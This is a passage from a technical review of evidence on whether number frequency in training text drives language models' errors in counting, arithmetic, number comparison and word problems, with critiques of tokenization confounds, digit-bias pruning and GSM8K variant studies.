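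Logistic regressions, which predict whether an answer is right from several factors at once, support the same conclusion. The researchers included the size of the correct count, its frequency and how common the listed items were. Frequency had a highly significant effect for both models and both kinds of list, while size had a significant effect for letters but not for words. Size and frequency overlapped little enough for a regression to separate them. The variance inflation factor, the usual measure of this overlap, was below 2, and the researchers had set a limit of 5. The invented example above would exceed that limit, at 5.3.

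The group also ran a test that matches numbers by size. They picked numbers at least twice as frequent as the numbers one or two places away, then compared accuracy on each with accuracy on its four neighbours. The models counted 100 lists for each common number and 25 for each neighbour, so the average size was the same in both sets. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers, and the difference was statistically significant.

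Numbers this much more common than their neighbours are probably mostly round, and accuracy in the five-model test often spiked at multiples of 10. The matched test therefore separates frequency from size but not from roundness. It also does not show that the models counted better when the answer was a common number, because a model that tends to guess round numbers will be right more often when the true count is round. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 answered 30 both for a list of 30 letters and for a list of 29.

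McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a list is proportional to the probability of the list given that answer, times the answer's overall probability. Suppose the list alone leads a model to favour 29 over 30 by three to two, but 30 is five times as common in text. The combined odds are then ten to three in favour of 30. If the model could count exactly, it would rule out 30 however common that number was in text.

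### From counting to arithmetic

Counting tests show that the frequency of the correct answer can affect accuracy when size is held constant. But the correlation in GPT-J's multiplication mainly concerns the frequency of the operands, and counting problems have no operands. The nearest equivalent is how common the listed items are. *Embers of Autoregression* compares letters with emojis and common words with rarer ones. Accuracy was higher for the rarer items in two of the four comparisons, and the only difference that was more than very small was GPT-3.5's higher accuracy on letters than on emojis. The counting results therefore only weakly support the idea that rare operands make a calculation harder.

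Another experiment in the paper is closer to arithmetic. The researchers asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 999. For 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 with the first formula but answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 with the second. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 were all significantly more accurate on the temperature formula. Llama 3 showed no significant difference, and Gemini 1.0 did badly on both.

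The difference cannot come from the starting numbers, because they were drawn from the same range, and the regressions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 controlled for the size of the input and the answer. The models are also unlikely to have simply recalled temperature tables, since few go up to 999 degrees. The result suggests that practice with a particular calculation matters, in addition to familiarity with its numbers. However, the models sorted numbers about as well in descending order as in ascending order, so practice did not make a difference in every task.

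### A model trained to reason

The same group later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to work through problems before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). They left out counting but kept the two formulas. o1-preview did about equally well on both formulas and used almost the same number of hidden reasoning tokens for each.

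The token count is useful because accuracy near 100% leaves little room for a difference between the formulas to show. On a different task, forming words from the first or second letters of other words, o1 got 100% and 99.9% right, but it used far more tokens for the less common version. The lack of a token difference between the formulas is therefore better evidence than the equal accuracy. On this arithmetic task, whatever disadvantage GPT-4 had with the rarer formula seems to have mostly disappeared in o1.

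Frequency still mattered for o1 in other tasks. When it decoded messages in a simple letter-shifting cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order seemed equally easy for it. On a harder version, in which all the words began with the same letter, o1 did better with alphabetical order, which is more common, so an easy test can hide a frequency effect. None of these experiments varied how common the operands were, so they do not show whether o1 would multiply by 24 more reliably than by 23.

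### Newer counting tests

Current models can count much further, but still not indefinitely. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, increasing the length by one item at a time. Each model with a measurable limit was nearly always right up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was exact up to 317 items, apart from a few isolated slips. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, turning it on left the median limit unchanged and used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

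Below the limit, 29 is about as easy as 30. Beyond it, answers that were wrong by more than ten clustered at round numbers, whatever the true count. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a number's general probability matters only when a model is uncertain of the count. But a preference for common numbers would not produce some of the other errors. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and its last digit stayed correct. This pattern persisted when the researchers asked for answers in words.

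The kind of item being counted also affects accuracy. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. They used the same list lengths for every kind of item, chosen to limit the effect of rounded answers. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best kind than on its worst, compared with 6 points for Kimi K2. Some gap between the best and worst of six scores is expected by chance, so 6 points may be noise, but 41 is unlikely to be. The gap for o3 hardly changed when the researchers equalized the number of tokens. The frequency of the answers cannot explain this gap, because the correct answers were the same numbers for every kind of item.

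A difference in accuracy between odd and even numbers could also be mistaken for an effect of frequency. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-32B on lists of common words fell to 25% or less at odd lengths. Because 12 is also more common than 11 or 13, some of this difference would contribute to a correlation between frequency and accuracy, whatever its cause.

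### Tokenization as a rival explanation

Some arithmetic errors depend more on how a tokenizer splits numbers than on how common the numbers are. GPT-3.5's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 it splits the operands into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, and the answer into 118, 315, 36. The answer's last token covers two digits, while each operand's last token covers one. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the groups line up.

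Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 on 1,300 additions, 100 for each combination of lengths, with and without commas in the numbers. When the answer had as many digits as the longer operand, the model was almost as accurate without commas as with them. When the answer was longer than both operands, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the right length, and every one of those had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. Such a regular error suggests that the model followed a flawed procedure rather than recalling similar sums.

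Numbers with commas are common in text, but this familiarity does not explain the improvement. Accuracy was about as high when other characters separated the groups, as in 8#302#080. This unusual format beat ordinary numbers without separators, the opposite of what we would expect if frequency determined accuracy. Adding spaces to give the model more tokens to process did not help, so additional computation was not the reason either. Accuracy did improve when GPT-3.5 first repeated the problem with the digits regrouped.

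They also looked for a frequency effect directly, using the order in which the tokenizer created its tokens as a rough guide to how common they are. Without separators, 238 of 425 errors (56%) replaced the correct token with a more common one, slightly more than the half expected by chance. With commas, 15 of 25 did, which could easily be chance. When the answer was wrong by one, the model picked the most common of the three candidate tokens about a third of the time, also as expected by chance. The bias towards common answers that was clear in counting was weak or absent here. GPT-3.5 may have been more capable than GPT-J, and token order is an imperfect substitute for counts from the training data.

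The direction of grouping is unlikely to explain GPT-J's results, since the operands had at most two digits, but how the answer is split into tokens could still matter. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with a single token for a three-digit answer has to work out the whole number in one step, while a model with one token per digit needs only the next digit at each step. If 432 has its own token and 414 does not, the model has to produce 432 in one step but can produce 414 in more than one.

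Singh and Strouse wanted someone to train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers, which is expensive at full scale. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) does this with small models that add three-digit numbers. The models had the same architecture, data and training method, but some used one token per digit and others one token per number. Tokenization changed how well the models performed and how they learned, mainly through how the answer was tokenized rather than the question. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites other controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently improved arithmetic.

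Older tokenizers could give a common three-digit number its own token but split a rarer neighbour in two. Newer tokenizers that treat all numbers of the same length alike remove this difference. With those tokenizers, any remaining difference in performance between 432 and 414 must come from something else, such as size, factors or the amount of training on each.

### Controls for a frequency study

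A sound test of two-digit multiplication would start by counting how often numbers appear in the model's own training data. It would count operands separately from answers, and worked calculations separately from other uses of a number. A corpus such as C4 is an acceptable substitute when the training data is secret, but it cannot show how often a particular calculation appeared in that data.

The test would then compare numbers of similar size and structure. For example, 23 is better compared with 29, which is also prime, than with 24. Both numbers should be multiplied by the same partners, and the products should have the same number of digits and tokens. Researchers also need to measure difficulty rather than assume it. Singh and Strouse found no relation between accuracy and the number of carries in GPT-3.5's additions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation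 in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 97.7% to 99.6% on two-digit operands and lower accuracy on four and six digits, but no steady decline as chains of carries got longer. It is therefore essential to match problems by length, but matching them by carries may make little difference.

Writing the same problem in different number formats keeps its size and difficulty constant. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models did substantially worse with every nonstandard format tested than with the standard one. But unfamiliar formats also change the tokens, so researchers need to vary familiarity and tokenization separately, as Singh and Strouse did with their separators.

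The problems must be hard enough to produce errors, unless researchers can read the model's probabilities, in which case they can detect a difference even if every answer is right. When there are errors, researchers can check whether the wrong answers are more common numbers than the right ones. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning*, recommend scoring each answer together with a marker for its end, because otherwise the probability of 2 includes some of the probability of 20. Their toolkit also keeps 24 of the 81 single-digit additions out of training and reports exact confidence intervals, which are wide with so few problems.

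Even with these controls, common and rare numbers may differ in some unmeasured way. Retraining a model on text with altered number frequencies is a stronger test, because the same number can then be common for one model and rare for another.

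## Number comparison, number representations and digit errors

A model can compare the sizes of two numbers without doing arithmetic if it recognizes both. If it recognizes rare numbers poorly, it should make errors when comparing them as well as when multiplying them. Several studies have looked for effects of number frequency on how models order numbers, how they represent them internally, and which digits they write in wrong answers.

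### Frequency and the number line

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, studied four documented training corpora and nine base models trained on them. (A base model has been through pretraining but no later training to follow instructions.) In each corpus they counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 and fitted a power law:

count(N) ∝ N^α.

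The exponent α describes how quickly numbers become rarer as they get larger. A number ten times as large appears a tenth as often if α is −1, and about a third as often if α is −0.5.

The exponent varies a lot with the text and the range of numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found an exponent of −0.77. With that exponent, a number ten times as large is about six times rarer. Pajot and colleagues found an inverse-square rule for numbers below 100 in books, which would make it a hundred times rarer. A smooth curve also leaves out the peaks at round numbers.

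Awad and colleagues then measured how each model spaces numbers internally. A model computes a long list of values for each token, called a hidden state. They collected hidden states for prompts containing numbers and used principal component analysis (PCA) to project these states onto the line along which they vary most. A factor β describes how the numbers are spaced on this line.

*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains how to calculate such a factor. The team averaged the positions of numbers around successive powers of ten and fitted the gaps between neighbouring averages to c × β^i, where c is a constant and i is the gap's position in the sequence. On a linear scale, the gaps from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold step takes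 up the same space, so β is 1. A β below 1 means that large numbers are packed more tightly than on a logarithmic scale.

They also tried random letter strings with as many tokens as the numbers, and a second projection, partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that best tracks the numbers' values.

| Model | β for numbers (PCA) | β for letter strings (PCA) | β for numbers (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
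| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 1.21 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.60 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.33 | 0.47 | 1.93 |

The choice of projection matters, because Pythia's number line is heavily compressed under PCA but much closer to evenly spaced under PLS. Pythia's β was almost the same for letter strings as for numbers, so some of the compression may come from the length of the numbers rather than their value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the PCA line barely kept the numbers in order (rank correlation 0.41), which makes its β hard to interpret.

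In the later study, Awad and colleagues found that models with a larger β, meaning less compression, compared numbers more accurately, as measured by the probabilities they assigned to the answers. They also found that β was larger for corpora in which large numbers were less rare. This is plausible because distinguishing large numbers helps a model more when it has to predict them often. The researchers call the evidence correlational.

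### Nine models but four corpora

Models trained on the same corpus share a single α, so the nine models supply only four values of it. Treating them as nine independent cases would overstate the evidence. Four corpora can be ranked in 24 ways, so even an exact match between their order by α and their order by β would occur by chance one time in 24, or one time in 12 if the reverse order also counted as a finding. An ordinary correlation over four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

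The corpora presumably differ in more than α, for example in size and in how much mathematics and code they contain. Developers who choose different corpora usually choose different tokenizers and training methods too. Any of these differences could affect how a model spaces numbers.

The two correlations also do not establish a link between a corpus and comparison accuracy. For example, if α and β correlate at 0.6, and β and accuracy also correlate at 0.6, the correlation between α and accuracy could be anything from −0.28 to 1. Because α describes a whole corpus, it also cannot show whether a model handles 23 worse than 24.

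Cacioli's results give some reason to doubt that frequency alone puts numbers in order. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both spaced numbers roughly logarithmically, but 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency showed no such gradient. Distances between the nouns correlated with their meaning (0.41 to 0.66) and only weakly with their frequency (0.04 to 0.17). This is compatible with Awad and colleagues' finding, since frequency could affect the spacing of a number line without creating the line.

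The models may not use the number line at the layer where it is clearest. Cacioli shifted Llama's hidden states in the direction of larger or smaller numbers while the model compared quantities. At an early layer, this changed the answers about four times as much as a shift in a random direction, but at the layer with the clearest logarithmic spacing it had hardly more effect than a random shift.

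### Errors in comparing numbers

People find it harder to compare numbers that are close in value, and some models do too. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model that compared three-digit numbers after 8,192 examples. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth.

Llama 3 8B showed no such pattern in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). The test used pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. The model made about as many mistakes when the hundreds digit differed as when the units digit did. It seems to have compared digits rather than quantities. Neither study counted how often the numbers appear in training text.

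How accurately a model compares two numbers can depend much more on their notation than on their values. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, as in 5.7 × 10² against 580, seven open models of about 7–8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70% (guessing would give 50%), and GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

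A simple classifier that read the smaller models' hidden states picked the larger number at least 93% of the time, so the models had the information they needed. But Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B nearly always answered with the second number, regardless of the values. After further training on the task, the seven models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Scientific notation is probably rarer than plain digits in most text, so frequency could be part of the explanation, but the researchers did not measure frequency.

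The wording of a question can also hide a model's ability. In one of Cacioli's tests, Mistral 7B scored 50% at comparing ordinary numbers such as 47 and 83, and Cacioli concluded that the model could not reliably use their size. But on another set of prompts that compared plain numbers, Llama scored 97.6% and Mistral 99.4%. The 50% score is therefore more likely to reflect the form of the question than poor recognition of the numbers.

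A well-known comparison error is to call 9.11 larger than 9.9 or 9.8. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B's output states that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Ni attributes the error to tokenization. Training text could also explain it, because section 9.11 of a document comes after section 9.9, as does version 9.11 of software after version 9.9. That would be an effect of how people use the numbers rather than how often they write them. None of these works tested either explanation by counting.

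*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) treats the error in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a prompt format problem. Two of its prompts ask whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger and differ only in whether they begin with "Q:". Each decimal's frequency in training text is the same for both prompts, so it cannot explain why a model would get one right and the other wrong.

### Whether rare numbers have worse representations

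Ni's review says that rare numbers have noisy embeddings because models are trained on too few examples of them. Razeghi and colleagues considered this explanation for GPT-J but doubted it. Ni assumes the link with frequency and does not measure it.

The one study here that correlates representations with the frequency of each number found nearly the reverse. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) placed each of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five different sentences, recorded the hidden states of three models, and measured each number's spread, which is the average distance of its five hidden states from their mean. Numbers that are more common in OpenWebText had a larger spread, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers appear in more varied contexts.

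A model can recognize a number well even when the number's representations have a large spread. It may represent 12 differently in a sentence about eggs and one about noon, and still be able to read the value exactly from both. The analysis also does not separate size from rarity, and the larger numbers on the list are mostly the rarer ones. The tendency for spread to fall with size almost disappeared when Cacioli subtracted each sentence's average effect. The fitted exponent went from between −0.031 and −0.046 to between −0.005 and −0.009, where zero would mean that spread does not change with size.

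*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* provides better evidence on recognition by decoding a number's value from its embedding. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the decoder got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong of the thousand numbers below 1,000. 0 and 4 are certainly not rare, though 977 may well be.

The decoder may have caused some of these misreadings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied an improved decoder to days and months. All the decoder's errors fell on the first item, even with the list reversed, and the team suspects that the method fails at zero.

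The misread numbers seem to cause errors in addition. The test used operands from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only one of the four misread numbers that could appear. It was in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the model's errors, more than ten times the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the problems. Subtraction showed no such excess. In that test, 4, 977 and 999 could all appear, and they were in 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

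Adjusting the four embeddings to match the rest lowered the error rate from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving those numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. Rarity was not the obvious reason for the misreadings in this small sample. In three OLMo 2 models, between 21% and 41% of the addition errors involved a misread number. Because OLMo 2's training data is public, someone could check directly whether the misread numbers are the rare ones.

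Štefánik and colleagues also corrected up to 30% of wrong multiplications and 42% of wrong divisions by pushing hidden states towards the pattern for the right answer. This intervention gives the model the answer, so it shows only that the later layers can use such a pattern, not that a blurred pattern caused the original errors.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what frequency does and does not contribute to number embeddings. They trained models with 300 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text, altering the numbers in different ways. They then checked the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 for a regular rise and fall every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which other researchers had taken as a sign that models understand numbers. They also measured how well a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (chance)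 to 100 (perfect).

| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another text | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | About 0 |

The regular pattern appeared in every case, even the last. The raw counts already contain it, because round numbers are more common than their neighbours. Frequency alone can therefore produce what looks like knowledge of numbers, but the usable knowledge came from the words and other numbers around each number.

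*FoNE*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, claims in its abstract that number embeddings mainly reflect how common the numbers are. Fu and colleagues found this roughly true of an LSTM, an older type of network, but not of the transformers that underlie most current language models. They did not vary how common each number was, so the experiment does not show whether a transformer represents rare numbers less well.

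### Benford's law and wrong digits

Arithmetic errors by language models often involve a single digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong sums were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. This raises the question of whether models favour the digits most common in their training text.

Low digits are more common at the start of numbers in many kinds of data. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

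P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. The law follows from a power law with an exponent of −1. If frequency is proportional to 1/N, the share of numbers between 1 and 10 that lie between d and d + 1 is ln((d + 1)/d) / ln 10, which is the same formula. The shares are the same between 10 and 100, and between each later pair of consecutive powers of ten. Cacioli found that first digits in OpenWebText were within one or two percentage points of the law.

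The first digits of numbers are unevenly distributed, and later digits are more even. Language models learned this pattern long before they could do much arithmetic. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) found that a small network's digit probabilities closely followed those in its data, including the more even distribution after the first digit.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, tested whether this preference leads to wrong answers. They first confirmed that digits in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus are skewed towards low values, much as Benford's law predicts. They then put together seven tasks:

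- addition and subtraction;
- multiplication;
- division;
- evaluating a function;
- finding a root to the nearest whole number;
- solving a linear equation;
- continuing a sequence.

Each task had more than 1,000 problems, chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 were equally common in the correct answers.

The six open models they tested wrote too many low digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, while 8 and 9 were much too rare. The first wrong digits in incorrect answers were skewed even more strongly towards low values and came close to Benford's law.

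This fits McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian account of counting errors, in which a model favors common answers when it is uncertain. The size of the bias is less certain, because an unbiased model's first wrong digits might not be evenly distributed. Digits that are equally common overall may be unequally common at each position, and errors are probably more frequent at some positions than others. Singh and Strouse also found little or no preference for common tokens in GPT-3.5's additions, so the bias may depend on the model or the task.

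### What pruning changed

Shao and colleagues traced the preference mainly to neurons in the models' later layers. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state when it is active. They scored how strongly each neuron favours each digit, and the scores summed over the model correlated at 0.949 with the digits' frequency in the corpus. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only ten digits and any two lists that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly.

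They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only where the model was about to write a digit, and restricted its output there to digits. The table gives the results for linear equations. The share of answers that went from right to wrong can be calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Share of 1s before (%) | Share of 1s after (%) | Wrong to right (% of problems) | Right to wrong (% of problems) | Change in accuracy (points) |
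|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.21 | 12.98 | 0.76 | 0.27 | +0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.49 | 10.87 | 1.94 | 1.75 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.85 | 14.13 | 5.05 | 4.37 | +0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.04 | 10.98 | 2.14 | 1.85 | +0.29 |

Pruning usually made 1s less common, so these neurons help to produce them. Accuracy barely changed. Across four tasks and four models, it rose in eleven cases, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 0.16 points.

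Shao and colleagues argue that the corrected answers are unlikely to be coincidental, but in three of the four models in the table, pruning spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. Gemma is the clearest example, because 2.14% of its answers went from wrong to right even though its share of 1s hardly changed. Any small disturbance to a model will correct some answers and spoil others. The main results compare pruned models only with intact ones. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how many corrections to expect from disturbance alone.

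Even a clear improvement would not show that digit frequencies in the corpus caused the bias. Pruning can show that certain neurons make a model write 1, but not how they came to do so. The model might have learned the bias from the general frequency of digits, from numbered lists, or from correct arithmetic, since products also tend to start with low digits. The paper's abstract describes the pruning as causal evidence that a bias from pretraining can affect behaviour, but its limitations section makes no causal claim about the training data. Supporting such a claim would require changing the data during training. The neuron analysis also covers Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, for which OLMo 2's corpus is only a stand-in.

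### Choosing between numbers in proportion

Frequency might also affect how a model compares numbers. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in which someone draws a marble from a bag containing, for example, 17 red and 99 blue marbles. A calibrated model would give "blue" a probability of 99/116, or 85%. None of the twelve models was close to well calibrated. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% instead of 50.2%.

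To look for an effect of frequency, the researchers counted the numbers in Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens, and defined the frequency gap between two numbers as

log |Freq(N₁) − Freq(N₂)|.

They then correlated this gap with the calibration error. In the eight base models, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 for marbles and 0.46 to 0.65 for similar word problems. They conclude that larger gaps tend to go with better calibration in models later trained to follow instructions, but those results are mixed. For marbles, the correlations ranged from −0.61 for GPT-4o mini to +0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B.

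The difference between the two kinds of model could arise without any effect of frequency. Two numbers with very different frequencies usually also differ a lot in size, so the correct probabilities are far from even. A model that always splits its probability evenly is right for 50 marbles against 50 but off by 35 points for 17 against 99. A model that always puts all its probability on one number, the larger if they differ, is off by 50 points in the first case and 15 in the second. The instruction-tuned models put too much probability on one option, and the base models spread theirs more widely. Their errors would therefore tend to change in opposite directions as the two numbers moved apart, even if every number were equally common.

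The formula is also weak because the gap mostly measures how common the more common number is. If one number occurs a million times and the other a thousand times, the difference is 999,000. If the rarer number occurs a hundred thousand times instead, the difference is still 900,000, and the logarithm hardly changes. A ratio of the two frequencies would be a better measure. Using pairs such as 20 and 40 or 23 and 46 would vary the frequencies while keeping the correct probabilities the same.

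## Word problems and written-out working

Razeghi and colleagues tested models on single calculations and took the first answer. Word problems need several calculations, and most models now write out their steps before they answer. Operand frequency could matter more in such problems because there are more chances to make an error on a rare number, or less because the steps may break a rare number into common ones.

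Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a 2021 set of about 8,500 school word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses one of these problems as an example, in which a boy writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. In a year he writes 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 pages.

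### Counting related phrases

In a word problem the wording matters as well as the numbers, so Wang and colleagues counted pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. They cut each question and its correct answer into runs of a few words. They then scored the similarity of each possible pair with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They kept the pairs that scored above a threshold, searched the Pile for them, and dropped any pair whose two phrases never occurred in the same document. They call the resulting list a task-gram table.

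For a question phrase x and an answer phrase y, the table gives the probability

P(y | x) = C(x, y) / C(x),

where C(x, y) is the number of documents that contain both phrases and C(x) is the count of the question phrase. If x occurs 1,000 times and 40 documents contain both, P is 0.04. The language model's own probability for y is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens of y, after reading the question and the correct answer up to that point. Distributional memorization is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities.

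The researchers applied this to the Pythia models on four kinds of task, after checking that the Pile contained no long word-for-word overlaps with the test questions.

| Task | Correlation with phrase counts | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| Exam questions that need calculation or logic (MMLU) | Weaker for three-word phrases, similar for five-word phrases | Falls |
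| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | None reported |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | None reported |

The trivia result is expected if models have to recall facts, but even there, this kind of memorization does not account for all of the accuracy. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed a similar measure through the training of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The measure peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy on the trivia questions kept rising. It mostly captures short phrases, since 89% of the matching word sequences were at most five tokens long.

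### Word problems the models could not solve

The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, too few to plot accuracy against phrase counts. Wang and colleagues therefore compared each model's written steps with the reference solution using BERTScore, which measures similarity by matching the tokens of one text with the most similar tokens of another. Similarity tended to rise with the phrase counts, most clearly in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

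Similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of accuracy. A solution that followed the reference sentence by sentence but ended with 12 × 52 = 604 would score almost as high as a correct one. The result supports only the narrow claim that a model's working looks more like the expected working when related phrases are common in its corpus. The model may or may not calculate better with common numbers.

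The correlation in the table does not depend on similarity scores, and it was not significant for Pythia or two OLMo models. To look for a trend, the researchers switched to the Kendall distance, which is the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance between the models' ranking and the ranking by counts grew with model size, and the researchers concluded that generalization drives the improvement on GSM8K.

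That conclusion goes too far. They define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model can score highly on it without reasoning at all. If a model assigned probabilities at random, they would conflict with the counts in about half of the comparisons. Accuracy was also below 5%, so there was little improvement to explain. And the phrase table probably misses the arithmetic itself, because there is no particular reason for an embedding model to represent "12 times 52" as similar in meaning to "624".

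In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instruction at the start of the prompt to use phrases that were either common or rare in the corpus. For Pythia, the three-word phrases in the common version occurred 45,029 times on average, against 43 in the rare version. The models did better on trivia with the common wording and slightly better on GSM8K with the rare wording. The largest difference on GSM8K was 7.9% against 6.3%, for an OLMo model trained to follow instructions. If the researchers used all 1,319 test problems, that is about 21 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. The experiment also used only one instruction of each kind, so any difference might come from something else about the wording.

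### The same problems with new numbers

Changing only the numbers in a problem tests their role more directly. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary, with conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

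For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the centre of the scores on the 50 new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was largest for models such as Gemma 2 9B, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Mathstral 7B, and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers proposed that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning, and cited the correlation that Razeghi and colleagues found as support. They also suggested that some GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data.

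The scores varied across the 50 sets by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce a spread this large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems will differ by about 18 points. A model with a perfectly reliable method would get the same score on every set, so these models did solve some versions of a problem and miss others. But the spread alone does not show that particular numbers caused the misses.

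The comparison with the original problems has a similar weakness. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points. All 25 models were also tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to contain easier numbers, every model would seem to get worse on the new versions.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged that the range did not increase significantly. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the new versions.

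The re-analysis covers 20 of the open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the new versions than on the original problems. The other twelve may still have dropped by a few points, because 100 original problems are too few to detect a drop that small reliably.

In four of the eight models, larger numbers went with lower accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in three of these four and in one other. They then tried four other prompts. Two used ordinary language, and two asked the model for a short Python program, which a computer ran.

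| Model | Other prompts with a significant drop | Explanation the researchers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral 7B | None | Patterns learned from training data |
| Llama 3 8B | None | Difficulty in calculating while following an unfamiliar format |
| Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct | None | None specific to the model |
| Phi-2 | Both in ordinary language | Slips in arithmetic with larger numbers |
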